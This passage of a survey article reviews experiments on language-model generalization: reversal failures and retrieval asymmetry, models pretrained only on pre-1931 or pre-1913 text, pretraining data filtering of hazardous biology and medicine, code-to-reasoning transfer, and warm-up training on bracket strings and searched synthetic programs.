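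The city results also fit the explanation based on labels, because both the training examples and the test questions gave the model "City 50337" and asked for something about it. The explanation fits less well with the finding that the models could also name the variable that stood for a given function, which runs in the opposite direction.

### The same facts in the prompt

As an earlier section described, Gemini 1.5 Flash could reverse Berglund and colleagues' facts almost perfectly when the facts were in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on them. A score near zero is odd because the model chose from four names, so guessing would score 25%. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always chose names that had been labels during training, whatever the description. It had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, and this overrode the content of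 the question.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning depends on the material. It was smaller for statements about nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversals in a set of 110 linked categories, which copied the relations among real animals and objects but used invented words. In that set, other facts could support the reversed one. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles can also use the fact that eagles have wings to infer that an eagle is a bird. Neither method did well when the training data gave only one fact about a category.

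To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues then put the training data in a prompt, had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Accuracy rose to about the level reached by prompting with the original data, and sometimes higher. The new sentences contained only information that the original data already implied, but they turned the missing conclusions into training targets.

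Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite ranking. With up to 200 of their training examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse than after fine-tuning on thousands of them, and it could not locate the cities at all. The tasks probably explain the difference. Reversing a fact requires only one sentence, which is in the prompt, while locating a city requires a calculation over many distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any steps. A current reasoning model could probably do the geometry from the prompt.

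### From fine-tuning to pre-training

Most of these experiments used fine-tuning. Only Allen-Zhu and Li, Wang and Sun, and Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models from scratch, and the last group did so for only one of their four datasets. This matters because fine-tuning and pre-training expose a model to facts in different ways. Berglund and colleagues trained their model on 3,600 short examples, ten times each, with a small group of names as labels. In pre-training, a model predicts millions of names in many contexts, so it is unlikely to learn the crude preference for certain names that Lampinen and colleagues found. The failure to produce a name from a description is more likely to occur after pre-training too, since it also appeared in models trained from scratch.

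Success after fine-tuning is just as hard to extend to pre-training. The models that identified Paris already knew its distance from many cities, or at least enough geography to estimate it. The experiment shows that they could connect new information to old knowledge, but not that pre-training on scattered documents would produce the same inference. Treutlein and colleagues note that real corpora contain many irrelevant documents, which might make the inference harder, but also more variety, which might help.

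Training from scratch avoids these problems but introduces others. Allen-Zhu and Li's main models had 124 million parameters and were trained only on biographies. A real corpus also contains questions, retellings and millions of well-documented people, all of which helped in their experiments. Their 9.7% figure therefore applies most closely to a fact that appears on one web page in a specialised format, with nothing similar elsewhere.

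### Left and right in the prompt

Pre-training also makes models better at finding what comes after an item in a prompt than what comes before it. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models strings of letters and digits and asked for the character next to a given one. In the string "k 7 Q m 2", for example, the character to the right of Q is m and the one to the left is 7. Every model was better at finding the character to the right, at every length from 10 to 50 characters. The gap remained when the prompt contained only worked examples, so the words "left" and "right" did not cause it.

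In theory, a transformer can learn the two tasks equally well. Veitsman and colleagues attribute the gap to attention heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier in the text. Some heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which helps predict ordinary text because repeated phrases tend to continue the same way. Others copy what came before it, and these are weaker after pre-training. Switching off the first kind ruined the models' ability to copy a string forwards but barely affected copying it backwards, and switching off the second kind did the reverse.

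The group then fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task separately. It learned to retrieve perfectly in both directions when the character occurred only once, even in strings up to twice as long as those in training. As the theory had predicted, some errors remained when a character occurred several times and the model had to find the last one.

This was a single model, older than the ones in the prompting tests, and it was fine-tuned on exactly the task it had to perform. But the heads that copy from the left were already active before fine-tuning, so at least part of the ability came from pre-training. The weakness can also affect practical tasks. Llama 3 models could list the changes in a software project's history almost perfectly in the order given, but made more mistakes when the task required the reverse order.

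## Models trained with part of the record left out

Fine-tuning can strengthen an ability that pre-training left weak, as it did for GPT-2's retrieval from the left, but it can't show which text the ability came from. Corpus counts and influence scores give only indirect evidence. The most direct test is to train a model from scratch on a corpus with some of the text removed and see what it can still do. If the model can do a task that the remaining text doesn't cover, it must have built the ability from text about other things.

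Kandpal and colleagues left out the documents relevant to a set of trivia questions. Other groups have left out much more, either by date or by subject. Some keep only text from before a certain year. Nobody then has to judge which documents matter, because everything invented later is missing, but an old corpus also differs from a modern one in style, quality and choice of subjects. Others remove a subject, such as medicine, from a modern corpus. This leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but a program has to classify which passages count as medicine, and it will miss some.

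### A model that stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. For comparison, they trained a second model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

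The twin models did about equally well on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. These skills therefore don't depend on web text in particular. But old books contain plenty of sums and well-formed sentences, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn either skill without examples.

Talkie did clearly worse than the web model on tests of knowledge, partly because many of the questions concern things that didn't exist in 1930. When the team removed those questions, the gap roughly halved. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from poor transcription of the old documents and from the mix of subjects those documents cover. The frequency effects described earlier may also contribute, since a fact that scientists knew in 1930 may appear in only a handful of old journals but on thousands of web pages.

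Plentiful text on something doesn't guarantee that a model learns it well. *Chronologic* (2026) tested whether models can write in the style of a given decade. Although talkie's corpus covers a whole century, the model was only modestly good at this, and its writing tended to sound more modern than real nineteenth-century prose. Its corpus probably contains more text from the later decades, and next-token training doesn't require a model to keep the decades apart when it writes.

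### Python from a few examples

Programming problems can test whether a model that has never read about digital computers can generalize beyond its training data. Levine and colleagues tested talkie and its twin, along with smaller pairs of the same kind, on problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks. Each prompt included several randomly chosen Python functions as examples. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

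This is a generous way to score. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average therefore has a 63% chance of getting credit, and one that succeeds once in a thousand has a 10% chance. Even so, the models trained on old text did far worse than the web-trained ones, which solved at most about a quarter of the problems. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

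The team's best example is a cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet and returning to the start after z. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, the function turns a letter x into

c = (x + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter y is number 24, so it becomes 29 mod 26 = 3, which is d. The prompt then gave the name and description of a second function that decodes such messages, and talkie had to write the body. It copied the encoding function and changed one character, the plus sign before the 5, to a minus:

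x = (c − 5) mod 26.

For the letter d, this gives 3 − 5 = −2, and Python's remainder for −2 is 24, so d turns back into y.

Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may well be. The notation was new to talkie, but the idea would not have been, since people wrote about ciphers and algebra long before 1930. However, a model that copies the example with small random changes could also make the right change at least once in 100 attempts, because a line this short has few places to change. The other 99 attempts would help to decide between these explanations, since a model that understood the task should change the plus to a minus much more often than it makes other edits.

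Solved examples in the prompt also did little to help Qwen 2.5 Coder with Gleam, although it programs well in other languages. The Gleam problems were harder than talkie's, but the result suggests that a few examples are a poor way to teach a model any new notation, so a lack of programming concepts can't fully explain talkie's low scores.

A larger model would show whether the slow improvement continues. In April 2026 the team was training one at the level of GPT-3, which it hoped to release that summer. It also estimated it could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Neither model seems to have appeared yet, and *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) still describes the 13-billion-parameter model as one of the largest of its kind. The team hopes such models will eventually allow tests of scientific discovery,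 including Demis Hassabis's proposed test with general relativity, which a later section covers.

### Scanning errors and leaks

Two flaws in the corpus affect the comparison between the twins, and they work in opposite directions. The first is bad transcription. Every document in talkie's corpus began on paper, and ordinary scanning software garbles many pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from the same works transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. AI-based scanners were more accurate, but they sometimes inserted modern facts, so they didn't solve the problem. The web model's training text didn't have these scanning errors, so the comparison probably understates what a model can learn from text of talkie's period. The near-equal scores on language and numeracy are also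 more impressive given talkie's garbled text.

The second flaw is leaked text, which makes a model's abilities look more general than they are. Modern text can get in when a catalogue gives a modern book the wrong date or when an old book has a recent introduction. The team filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

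Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how common such leaks are. They asked the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events from after its cutoff. It showed some real knowledge of about nine of them (0.9%) and gave the right year for none of those. The test can miss leaks, because the model showed knowledge of only 53.3% of events from before the cutoff, which it could have learned about in training. The test also covers facts, not computer code, but talkie would probably have written better Python if much code had leaked into the corpus.

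The same test is another case where the form of a question can hide what a model has learned. The base version of talkie answered fully correctly for 2.9% of the earlier events, and the chat version for 34.5%. Most of this gain probably comes from learning to answer questions, though the chat version also learned from conversations with Claude, a modern model, and could have picked up some facts from them.

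### An earlier cutoff and older wording

Luo and colleagues also trained a model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its corpus has only 54 billion tokens, nearly all from a collection of Harvard Library books, and they trained on it for about two and a half passes. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on the ARC-Challenge science test, where talkie scored 35.6% and guessing would score about 25%. The group nevertheless considers TypewriterLM's score a sign of some reasoning ability.

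Some modern text got into this corpus as well. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The group traced both to serials that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The catalogue listed every volume under the year its series began, so the corpus included later volumes.

Low scores on modern tests may partly reflect unfamiliar wording. To check this, Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, and kept the questions about activities that people did before 1800, such as cooking and fishing. They had Claude rewrite these in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

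| Model | Text up to | Original (%) | Old activities only (%) | Older wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern activities barely changed the scores, but the older wording cut Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than 2. Claude may have made the questions harder or easier overall, but that alone would have moved all the scores in the same direction. Much of the modern models' advantage on this test therefore seems to be local by form. The table doesn't include talkie's web twin, so the models it compares differ in size and amount of training as well as in the age of their training text.

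### Software repair

HumanEval tests what a model can learn from a prompt. Ricardo Olmedo instead fine-tuned both twins on a harder programming task, repairing real software. The training data were 100,000 trajectories, or records of an AI agent reading files, running commands and editing code to make a repair. Both models were trained for the same number of steps with the same settings. Olmedo then tested them on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix a reported fault in an existing project. The results are on two Hugging Face model cards, ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder*.

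| Pre-training text | Problems solved in each run | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48 ± 0.69 |
| Modern web | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75 ± 1.04 |

The figures after the ± signs match the standard deviations between runs. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

√(0.69²/5 + 1.04²/3) ≈ 0.67 points.

The difference is 1.27 points, or about six problems, which is a little under two standard errors. About half of it comes from the web model's one good run. The web model may be slightly better, but eight runs aren't enough to be sure.

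These scores could mean that training on the modern web first makes little difference to how well a model learns to repair software. The 1930 model had to learn what a file, a function and a bug are from the trajectories, and it still nearly caught up. If so, a good command of English and some ability to reason are enough preparation, and a model can get both from any large body of text. That would be strong evidence for general ability.

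The scores could equally mean that both models were too weak for the test to show a difference between them. The 20 or so problems they solved may need only simple fixes that appear often in the trajectories, in which case neither corpus contributed much. The fine-tuning data were also large. In *mini-coder*, another of Olmedo's projects, 400,000 trajectories of this type came to about 5.5 billion tokens. If the trajectories for talkie were about as long, they held over a billion tokens, nearly 50 times as much text as the Gleam training described earlier.

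*mini coder 1.7b* reports a much higher score on a similar test, 18.6%, for a modern model with 1.7 billion parameters, about an eighth of talkie's size. That model was fine-tuned on four times as many trajectories, and it started from Qwen 3, whose pre-training was far longer and included much more code. A Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 4.0% without any fine-tuning on trajectories, close to what both talkie models scored after fine-tuning.

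The second reading therefore seems safer. The web twin isn't strong at programming either, and FineWeb consists of web pages rather than software projects, so the twins may differ less in their exposure to code than their dates suggest. A useful control would be a randomly initialized network trained on the same trajectories. If it also solved about 20 problems, pre-training on either corpus would have contributed almost nothing, and if it solved none, both must have supplied something the task requires.

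### Removing a subject

Removing text by subject avoids most of the problems with old text, because the filtered and unfiltered models learn from the same modern sources. Most of this work is about safety. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can keep a model from learning about a hazardous area of biology by leaving text about it out of the pre-training data.

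Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list. In the strict version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in a smaller, more carefully chosen set used at the end of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the smaller set, and the researchers removed only 4.96% of that set. They repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

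Measuring what the models had failed to learn was harder. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the usual multiple-choice test of this subject, and always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, which left 868. They also ran a version with 1,076 questions that compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

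In this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filter had less effect on multiple choice, but the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Scores barely changed on reading comprehension, common sense and the non-biology parts of the MMLU exam, or on school and college biology, the closest harmless subject.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep or discard a page about farming that contains two sentences about a disease. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in its English training documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests a filter that works on individual tokens instead. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from a corpus of educational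 web pages and checked whether the models still learned biology.

They used a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, taking account of the words on both sides, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They then changed the training loss to

L = −Σ mᵢ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens),

where mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Suppose that the text is "the nurse inserted the catheter slowly" and the classifier marks "inserted the catheter". The model reads all six words, but training never scores its predictions of those three, so it gets no practice at producing them. In a stricter version, a blank marker also replaces the medical words, and the model never sees them at all.

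Rathi and Radford trained models of different sizes, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared their losses on medical text. At the largest size, the model trained with the strict filter did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The difference suggests that models can learn a lot about medicine from passages in documents about other things.

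But the figure of 7,000 exaggerates the drop in medical ability. A model that has never predicted a medical word will give such words very low probabilities, which raises its loss on medical text whatever its other abilities. Rathi and Radford recognise this problem and also tested the largest models on questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. On consumer health questions, the models with token filtering gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer gave a red eye as a possible cause of a red eye. Another was fluent but wrongly listed cancer and heart disease among the causes of dry lips.

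Scores on biology questions fell slightly after token filtering, and scores on other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change. On medical exams, the remaining text produced almost none of the full corpus's improvement over guessing, so the transfer ratio T was close to zero, even though the remaining text included a great deal of biology.

Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, which fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Larger models train on more text and can store more, so they should have made up some of the loss if they could work out much of medicine from biology and chemistry. This is good evidence that models learn medicine mainly from medical text, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters.

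These results don't show that reasoning is local in the same way. Medical exams mainly test facts, such as a drug's side effects, that a model can't deduce from text on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues' tests of hazardous biology also largely cover facts. A stronger test of the locality hypothesis would remove a way of reasoning, such as arithmetic or proof by contradiction, from the training data. That would be much harder, because these appear in text on almost every subject.

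Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the filtered models' internal states. These classifiers could tell medical words from others almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model, but they were much worse at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The researchers suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate words they had been trained on from words they hadn't, which requires no knowledge of medicine.

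### Restoring what the filter removed

If filtering had only hidden an ability, a little further training should bring it back, as it usually does after unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered model to which they had applied Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the scrambling, so the knowledge must still have been there. The filtered models learned nothing about the missing subject from the same fine-tuning.

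The group then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about that subject, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to learning it throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' pre-training data, so they might still learn the subject from more text.

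Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their largest models needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. They compared this with the amount needed after RMU, another unlearning method:

| How medicine was removed | Medical text needed to catch up (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 |
| Not scoring medical tokens | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens with a blank | 13 |

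All the models eventually caught up, and larger ones needed less medical text to do so, relative to the size of their pre-training. A model needed only slightly more text after document filtering than after unlearning. The filtered model had probably learned a fair amount of medicine from the passages the filter missed.

By comparison, Qwen 2.5 Coder needed only a little further pre-training to write working Gleam. It could already program and mainly had to learn the notation, while a model without medical knowledge has to learn each fact. The experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the amount of training needed to restore an ability depends on how much of it a model can learn from other subjects.

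A model can score higher on a test after fine-tuning without having learned the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models on documents full of false statements about the hazardous subject, hoping to lower the models' scores further, but the scores often rose instead. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the group suspects that the models got better at exploiting cues in the test questions.

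The filtered models could also use facts they had never learned when the prompt supplied them. The group wrote 1,000 questions about research papers in the hazardous area, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They could therefore understand text on a subject that the filter had largely removed, though their corpus still contained plenty of ordinary biology to help with the vocabulary. Rathi and Radford's models, which had seen much less of the relevant vocabulary, might find this harder. When a question contained a medical term, they could repeat it but almost always used it wrongly.

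## Whether code and artificial data improve other skills

Researchers can leave a subject out of the corpus to see how much of it a model can learn from other text, or add a kind of data to see whether other skills improve. If training on computer programs makes a model better at reasoning in English, some of what it learned from the programs must apply outside programming. Many developers believe this happens. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, point out that code made up 4.5% of the pre-training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3.

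### Adding data and replacing it

Whether code helps or harms a model can depend on whether it is added to the English training data or replaces some of it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model trained on 100 billion tokens of English scores 50 on a reasoning test, that training on 30 billion tokens of code raises the score by 2 points, and that removing 30 billion tokens of English lowers it by 3. The model would score 52 if the code were added and 49 if it replaced English. Both results would be correct, but the second includes the effect of losing English. Replacement is the relevant test for a developer with a fixed computing budget, while addition comes closer to measuring whether the model learned anything useful from code.

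Addition is also flawed, because the model with code trains for longer. A fair test needs a third model trained on 130 billion tokens of English. If that model scores 54, the transfer ratio T is (52 − 50) / (54 − 50) = 0.5, so the code raised the score half as much as the same amount of extra English would have.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used both a replacement design and an additive design to train models with 374 million parameters. In the replacement design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which 0% to 90% were code. In the additive design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of web text plus code, which made up as much as half of the total. They trained five models for each mixture, as well as English-only models with matching training lengths.

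They then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. The table gives the slope as the change in points from no code to all code, so the real mixtures produced smaller changes:

| Task | Code replaces text | Code added | Same amount of text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning sentences into logical formulas, new structures | +14.7 | +16.5 | −4.8 |
| Five-digit arithmetic, multiple choice | +12.1 | +39.7 | not reported |
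| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −41.6 | −26.3 | −19.3 |
| General knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 | not reported |

The first row is the best evidence of transfer. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned the models on sentences in which a phrase such as "on the bed" only ever described the object, then tested them on sentences in which it described the subject. At the largest additive mixture, the fitted lines give an accuracy of about 24% with code and 15% with the same amount of extra English. The models with more code had apparently learned more about which word fills which role, since they were hardly better at balancing brackets, which both programs and the formulas require.

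The arithmetic gain from adding code is less convincing, since some of it may come from training for up to twice as long. The smaller gain in the replacement design doesn't have this problem, though accuracy there peaked at 40–50% code and then fell. Missing text can't fully explain the loss in general knowledge, because the models with code in the additive design also did worse, even though they had seen just as much English as the model without it.

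Petty and colleagues also tested the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a large and varied collection. They compared the slopes of performance against code percentage with the slopes they got after shuffling the percentages. For multiple-choice tasks in the replacement design, the real slopes were more spread out (p = 0.0002) and their upper quartile was higher (p = 0.005), but the average gain was not significant (p = 0.10). They conclude that code helps on balance, though the results seem to support a weaker claim, that code helps some tasks and harms others.

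### Two larger studies that disagree

Aryabumi and colleagues tested only replacing text with code. They trained six models with 470 million parameters, each on 200 billion tokens, of which between 0% and 100% were code. English reasoning was best at 25% code, with a relative gain of 3.4% over no code. World knowledge fell by 3.4% at that mixture and by 31% at 75% code. They trained only one model per mixture, so a difference of 3.4% could easily be chance.

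Changing the order of the training data had a larger effect. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained on text throughout, and the ranking was the same at 2.8 billion parameters. But it scored about 14% lower than the text-only model on world knowledge, based on the published ratios. A model that started on an even mix of code and text kept most of the reasoning gain without losing world knowledge.

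Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. They separated standalone programs, stripped of comments, from pages that mix code with explanation. They then trained models with and without the standalone programs, and filled the gap with more of everything else. In their main experiment, the model with code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, again in relative terms. They also published raw scores for several smaller models, including one with 5 billion parameters:

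| Training data | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45.1 | 35.4 |
| No standalone code | 46.6 | 23.1 |
| No mathematics | 26.7 | 34.1 |

Including code lowered this model's mathematics score by 1.4 points, while including mathematical text raised it by 18.4. Dividing the first change by the second gives a rough T of −0.08 from code to mathematics. The same calculation gives 0.10 from mathematics to programming. Both values are close to zero, though neither is a true T, since the two kinds of data may have made up different shares of the corpus.

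The negative sign doesn't mean that code damages mathematical ability, because Zhao and colleagues replaced the code partly with mathematical text, so the model without code was trained on more mathematics. Their claim that code does the most harm on hard problems is also shaky. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, code lowered the main model's score by 47%, but all four smaller models did better with code than without it.

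Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found gains because they counted mixed material as code. Aryabumi and colleagues did include web markup such as HTML. When they replaced 15% of a code-only corpus with notebooks, discussion threads and similar material, reasoning improved by 6.3%. But replacing 10% with machine-written Python problems improved it by 9%, which fits the explanation less well unless the wording of the problems caused the improvement. Zhao and colleagues kept the mixed pages in both of the models they compared, so their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

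The researchers also increased the share of mathematical text laid out in explicit steps, without increasing the total amount of mathematics. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56%, though scores on easier school problems fell. The chosen texts covered the same subject as the tests and were about five times as long as the comparison samples, so the result is better evidence for the value of good teaching material than for transfer between subjects.

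Other studies don't give a simple answer either. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and estimated that 15–25% code is best for tasks in English. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code and found that more code was associated with lower scores on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but slightly higher scores on a third such test. It is hard to describe this as a gain in reasoning when the direction of the effect differs between such similar tests.

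### Training on brackets first

Some of the benefit of training on source code may come from the English words in its comments and names. Training on artificial symbols rules this out. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models briefly on strings of brackets before training them on English. In the most useful kind of string, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, but pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]".

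To predict such a string, a model has to track which brackets are still open, however long ago they opened. Predicting English requires similar tracking. In "the keys to the cabinet by the doors are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", several words earlier.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained only on English needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain loss. With a warm-up on about 30 million tokens of brackets, it needed 1.10 billion tokens in all, 33% fewer. The group calculated that each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. In a smaller model, a warm-up on brackets also worked better than one on additional English, so T is greater than 1, assuming the extra English helped at all.

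Three controls suggest that the structure of the strings matters. Random strings made the models worse. Repeating strings, such as 123123, didn't help with English either. The third control used strings with the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples as the real ones, but that didn't obey the closing rule. These always worked less well than the real strings, although matching longer sequences helped.

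Hu and colleagues then tested whether the model used the same attention heads for English as for brackets. They found the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the model on English, and switched off the other half. The model did worse than with all its heads, but much better than with a random half switched off (p well below 0.001), so it had reused at least some of the bracket heads.

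*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of rules, such as sorting a sequence, removing duplicates, and tracking a stack (a pile in which only the top item can be removed). Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters that first trained on a little of this data needed 55% of the usual English, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics to reach the same loss.

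Jiang and colleagues also tested how the warm-up changes the network. Small models that had first trained on brackets learned to look up an item in a list with 98% accuracy, compared with 10% for models that hadn't. When they shuffled the symbols within the best training sequences for a task, the benefit disappeared. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of the benefit, so the warm-up had done more than set the weights to a useful size.

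In another test, they copied only some of the weights into a new model and reset the rest. When the original model had practised copying sequences and the new one was trained on lookup, transferring only the attention layers gave an accuracy 80 points higher than transferring all the weights. The other layers had evidently learned something that interfered with lookup. The attention layers also mattered more for pure code, but for English the benefit came mainly from the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. So "copying" or "nesting" is probably too simple a name for what carries over, and what carries over may differ from one target to another.

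### Programs found by search

People designed all of these rules by hand. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) automated the design. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a Python program that generates sequences of letters, digits and punctuation, with no English words. A rule for reversing might produce "K7Q->Q7K". A network with only 0.69 million parameters trains on these sequences and then on the target data, such as encyclopedia articles. Claude receives the score and a short sample of the target data, and rewrites the program. If the score improves, the search keeps the new program and continues training the same network. Otherwise, it restores the last successful version of both. Each search has ten rounds.

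Networks from different searches have trained for different lengths of time, so Gu and colleagues made a separate, matched comparison. They trained a new network for 60,000 steps on each final program, then for up to 10,000 steps on the target data. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely characters. These are the averages and standard deviations over nine runs:

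| Earlier training | Encyclopedia articles | Children's stories | Code (CodeParrot) | Code (CodeSearchNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program from the search | 5.28 ± 0.13 | 2.81 ± 0.08 | 3.21 ± 0.09 | 4.00 ± 0.18 |
| Claude's first program | 5.46 ± 0.04 | 2.88 ± 0.02 | 3.29 ± 0.03 | 4.30 ± 0.45 |
| 28 hand-written rules | 5.47 ± 0.03 | 2.89 ± 0.03 | 3.30 ± 0.02 | 4.50 ± 0.55 |
| Jiang's group's rules | 5.69 ± 0.07 | 2.94 ± 0.03 | 3.39 ± 0.05 | 4.77 ± 0.58 |
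| None | 5.60 ± 0.05 | 2.93 ± 0.06 | 3.20 ± 0.02 | 5.51 ± 0.42 |

The search clearly improved on the other artificial data. Its program beat Claude's first attempt in 30 of 36 paired runs, by 0.155 on average (p < 0.001). This p-value understates the uncertainty, because the nine runs for each dataset share only three searches.

The advantage over no earlier training is less consistent across datasets. It averages 0.486, but nearly 80% of that comes from CodeSearchNet, and CodeParrot shows no advantage. On three of the four datasets, the rules from Jiang and colleagues did slightly worse than no earlier training, although they had worked well in the original study. The amount of training on symbols may explain this. Gu and colleagues trained for six times as many steps on symbols as on the target data, while Jiang and colleagues needed symbols amounting to only 0.1–0.3% of the data. Hu and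 colleagues also found that too long a warm-up does harm.

### Puzzles, and programs made for something else

The same small networks also learned four kinds of puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), sliding tiles (the 8-puzzle), pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), and combining numbers to reach a total (Countdown). Every network trained on solved examples of the puzzle before the test. The table gives the percentage of new puzzles solved:

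| Earlier training | Blocksworld | 8-puzzle | Sokoban | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program searched for on this puzzle | 21.6 | 24.6 | 8.6 | 16.1 |
| Program searched for on encyclopedia text | 15.8 | 20.7 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| 28 hand-written rules | 1.9 | 17.2 | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| None | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

T is 0.73, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.87 when the encyclopedia program is the source and the puzzle's own program is the target data. A program tuned to help with encyclopedia articles therefore gave most of the benefit of one tuned to the puzzle. For the hand-written rules, T is 0.68 on the 8-puzzle and 0.76 on Countdown, but only 0.09 on Blocksworld and 0.15 on Sokoban. These values are imprecise, and the encyclopedia program's lead over the hand-written rules was not significant on any single puzzle.

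The Blocksworld result is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Six of nine runs with the puzzle's own program solved some problems and three solved none. A solution takes about 31 moves, all of which must be right, so a modest gain in accuracy per move can look like a sudden new ability. If errors are independent, a network that gets 90% of moves right solves about 4% of the problems, and one that gets 98% right solves 53%.

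To test whether Claude had put knowledge of the puzzle into the program, Gu and colleagues repeated the Blocksworld search without telling Claude what the task was. None of the 298 rules it added concerned planning, and the networks still solved 19.6% of the problems. The results varied so much that comparing nine runs of each kind could miss a difference of 20 points, but the programs didn't need rules about planning to be useful. The original 28 hand-written rules, which cover nesting, copying, state tracking and the like, still produced 43–74% of the data in the final programs, depending on the task.

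### A faster start

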